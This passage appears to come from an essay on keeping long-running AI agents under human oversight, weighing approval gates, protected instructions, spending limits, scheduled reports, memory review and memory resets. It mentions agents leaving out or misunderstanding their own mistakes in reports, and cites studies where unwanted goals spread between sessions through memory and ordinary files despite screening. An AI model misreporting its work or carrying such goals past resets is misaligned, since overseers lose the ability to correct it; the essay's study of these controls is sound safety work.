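Approval steps enforced outside the model stop the agent before risky actions, such as deleting files or spending money. They restore the user's chance to intervene, but base it on an action's risk instead of how much text has accumulated. They work even if the agent has forgotten that it should ask. However, the developer has to anticipate which actions are risky, and frequent requests encourage people to approve without reading.

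Requiring approval also wastes time when nobody is there to give it. If the agent in the running example needs approval once every 50 steps, it will make its first request after about 27 minutes and may wait until morning. Developers can reduce the lost time by letting the agent do other work while it waits and by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Drexler suggests that a system could also ask for advice when it expects people to care about an action and is unsure whether they would approve. This would cover risks that nobody had listed, but it relies on the system's own judgement, so it works better as an addition to enforced approval than as a replacement.

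**Protected instructions**, which the harness reinserts after each compaction, restore the benefit of having the user repeat the rules at the start of a new session. The compaction experiments support using them, and so does the work on goal drift, in which forceful statements of the goal and regular reminders both reduced drift. The main drawback is upkeep, because somebody has to remove rules that no longer apply. They also can't help with a mistake that no rule covers.

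**Limits on time or spending** come closest to recreating the stop at a full window. The developer can set the limit to suit the task, and it stays the same when the next model has a larger window. It should apply to the whole job, including automatic restarts, or a script could begin another run each time the agent reached it. The agent should also stop early enough to explain what it has done, because otherwise the limit leaves work half-finished, as a full window did. With a budget of $100, the harness could prompt it at $90 to finish its current step and write a report.

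An agent with a two-hour limit and eight hours of work will sit idle for most of the night if its user is asleep. A limit also stops runs regardless of how well they are going. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a new agent or an unfamiliar task, and a team could raise the limit as it learns how often the work needs correcting.

Scheduled reports let the agent continue while giving the user some of the information that a stop would have provided. They suit work that people can easily undo. The agent may leave out or misunderstand its own mistakes, particularly after compaction, so the harness should attach evidence to each report that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as test results and a list of changed files.

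Someone also has to read the reports. If each agent sends one every hour and each report takes ten minutes to read properly, a person with six agents has no time for anything else. Shorter reports would take less time to read, but would also make it easier to miss a problem. If nobody reads the reports when they arrive, they are useful only for working out afterwards what went wrong.

**Human review of saved memory** addresses the stronger version of the argument, because it limits what an agent can carry from one session to the next. Anthropic's dreaming feature already lets developers do this. Reviewing is manageable if the memory is small, like Claude Fable 5's nine files in Pokémon, but probably not if it runs to hundreds of files, as Claude Sonnet 3.7's did.

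Screening also rejects useful lessons. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate of harmful saved updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. If both percentages have the same base, the system missed between two and three improvements for each harmful update it avoided. The safeguards made the system less likely to accept updates, but no better at telling good ones from bad. Its judgements agreed with later results only about 56% of the time.

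These safeguards were automatic, and a person who knows the project might do better. But human reviewers also struggle if they see only the text of a memory. For example, a reviewer can't tell from the sentence "The customer prefers weekly invoices" whether it is true, out of date or wrong. When Das and colleagues had a model check each note on its text alone, unwanted goals still got through in 27% of runs, down from 58%. Saving the evidence with each memory and recording which tasks it applies to would make review more accurate, but would require more storage and reading.

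A developer can also restore resets by clearing the memory at regular intervals. Mallen suggests this along with separate memories for different groups of agents, repeated safety tests during use, and a monitor without access to the shared memory. Separate memories limit how far a bad note can spread, but they stop agents in different groups from learning from one another. Errors in the memory can't mislead a monitor that never sees it, but the monitor may lack the background to recognise a bad action.

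Clearing the memory tool's contents isn't a complete reset if other files remain. In one comparison by Das and colleagues, removing the memory tool reduced the spread of unwanted goals from 71% of runs to 11%. In the remaining 11%, the goals spread through ordinary files that the next agent opened during its work. A complete reset also has to clear the agent's working files, which may contain the project itself.

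Regularly clearing an agent's memory erases what it has learned, so this practice suits short, repetitive tasks better than a project that lasts for months. It also erases corrections. If a user tells the agent never to contact a certain client, and the agent saves that only in its own memory, the next reset deletes the rule. Developers who clear an agent's memory should therefore keep the user's rules and corrections in a separate file that the agent can't change.
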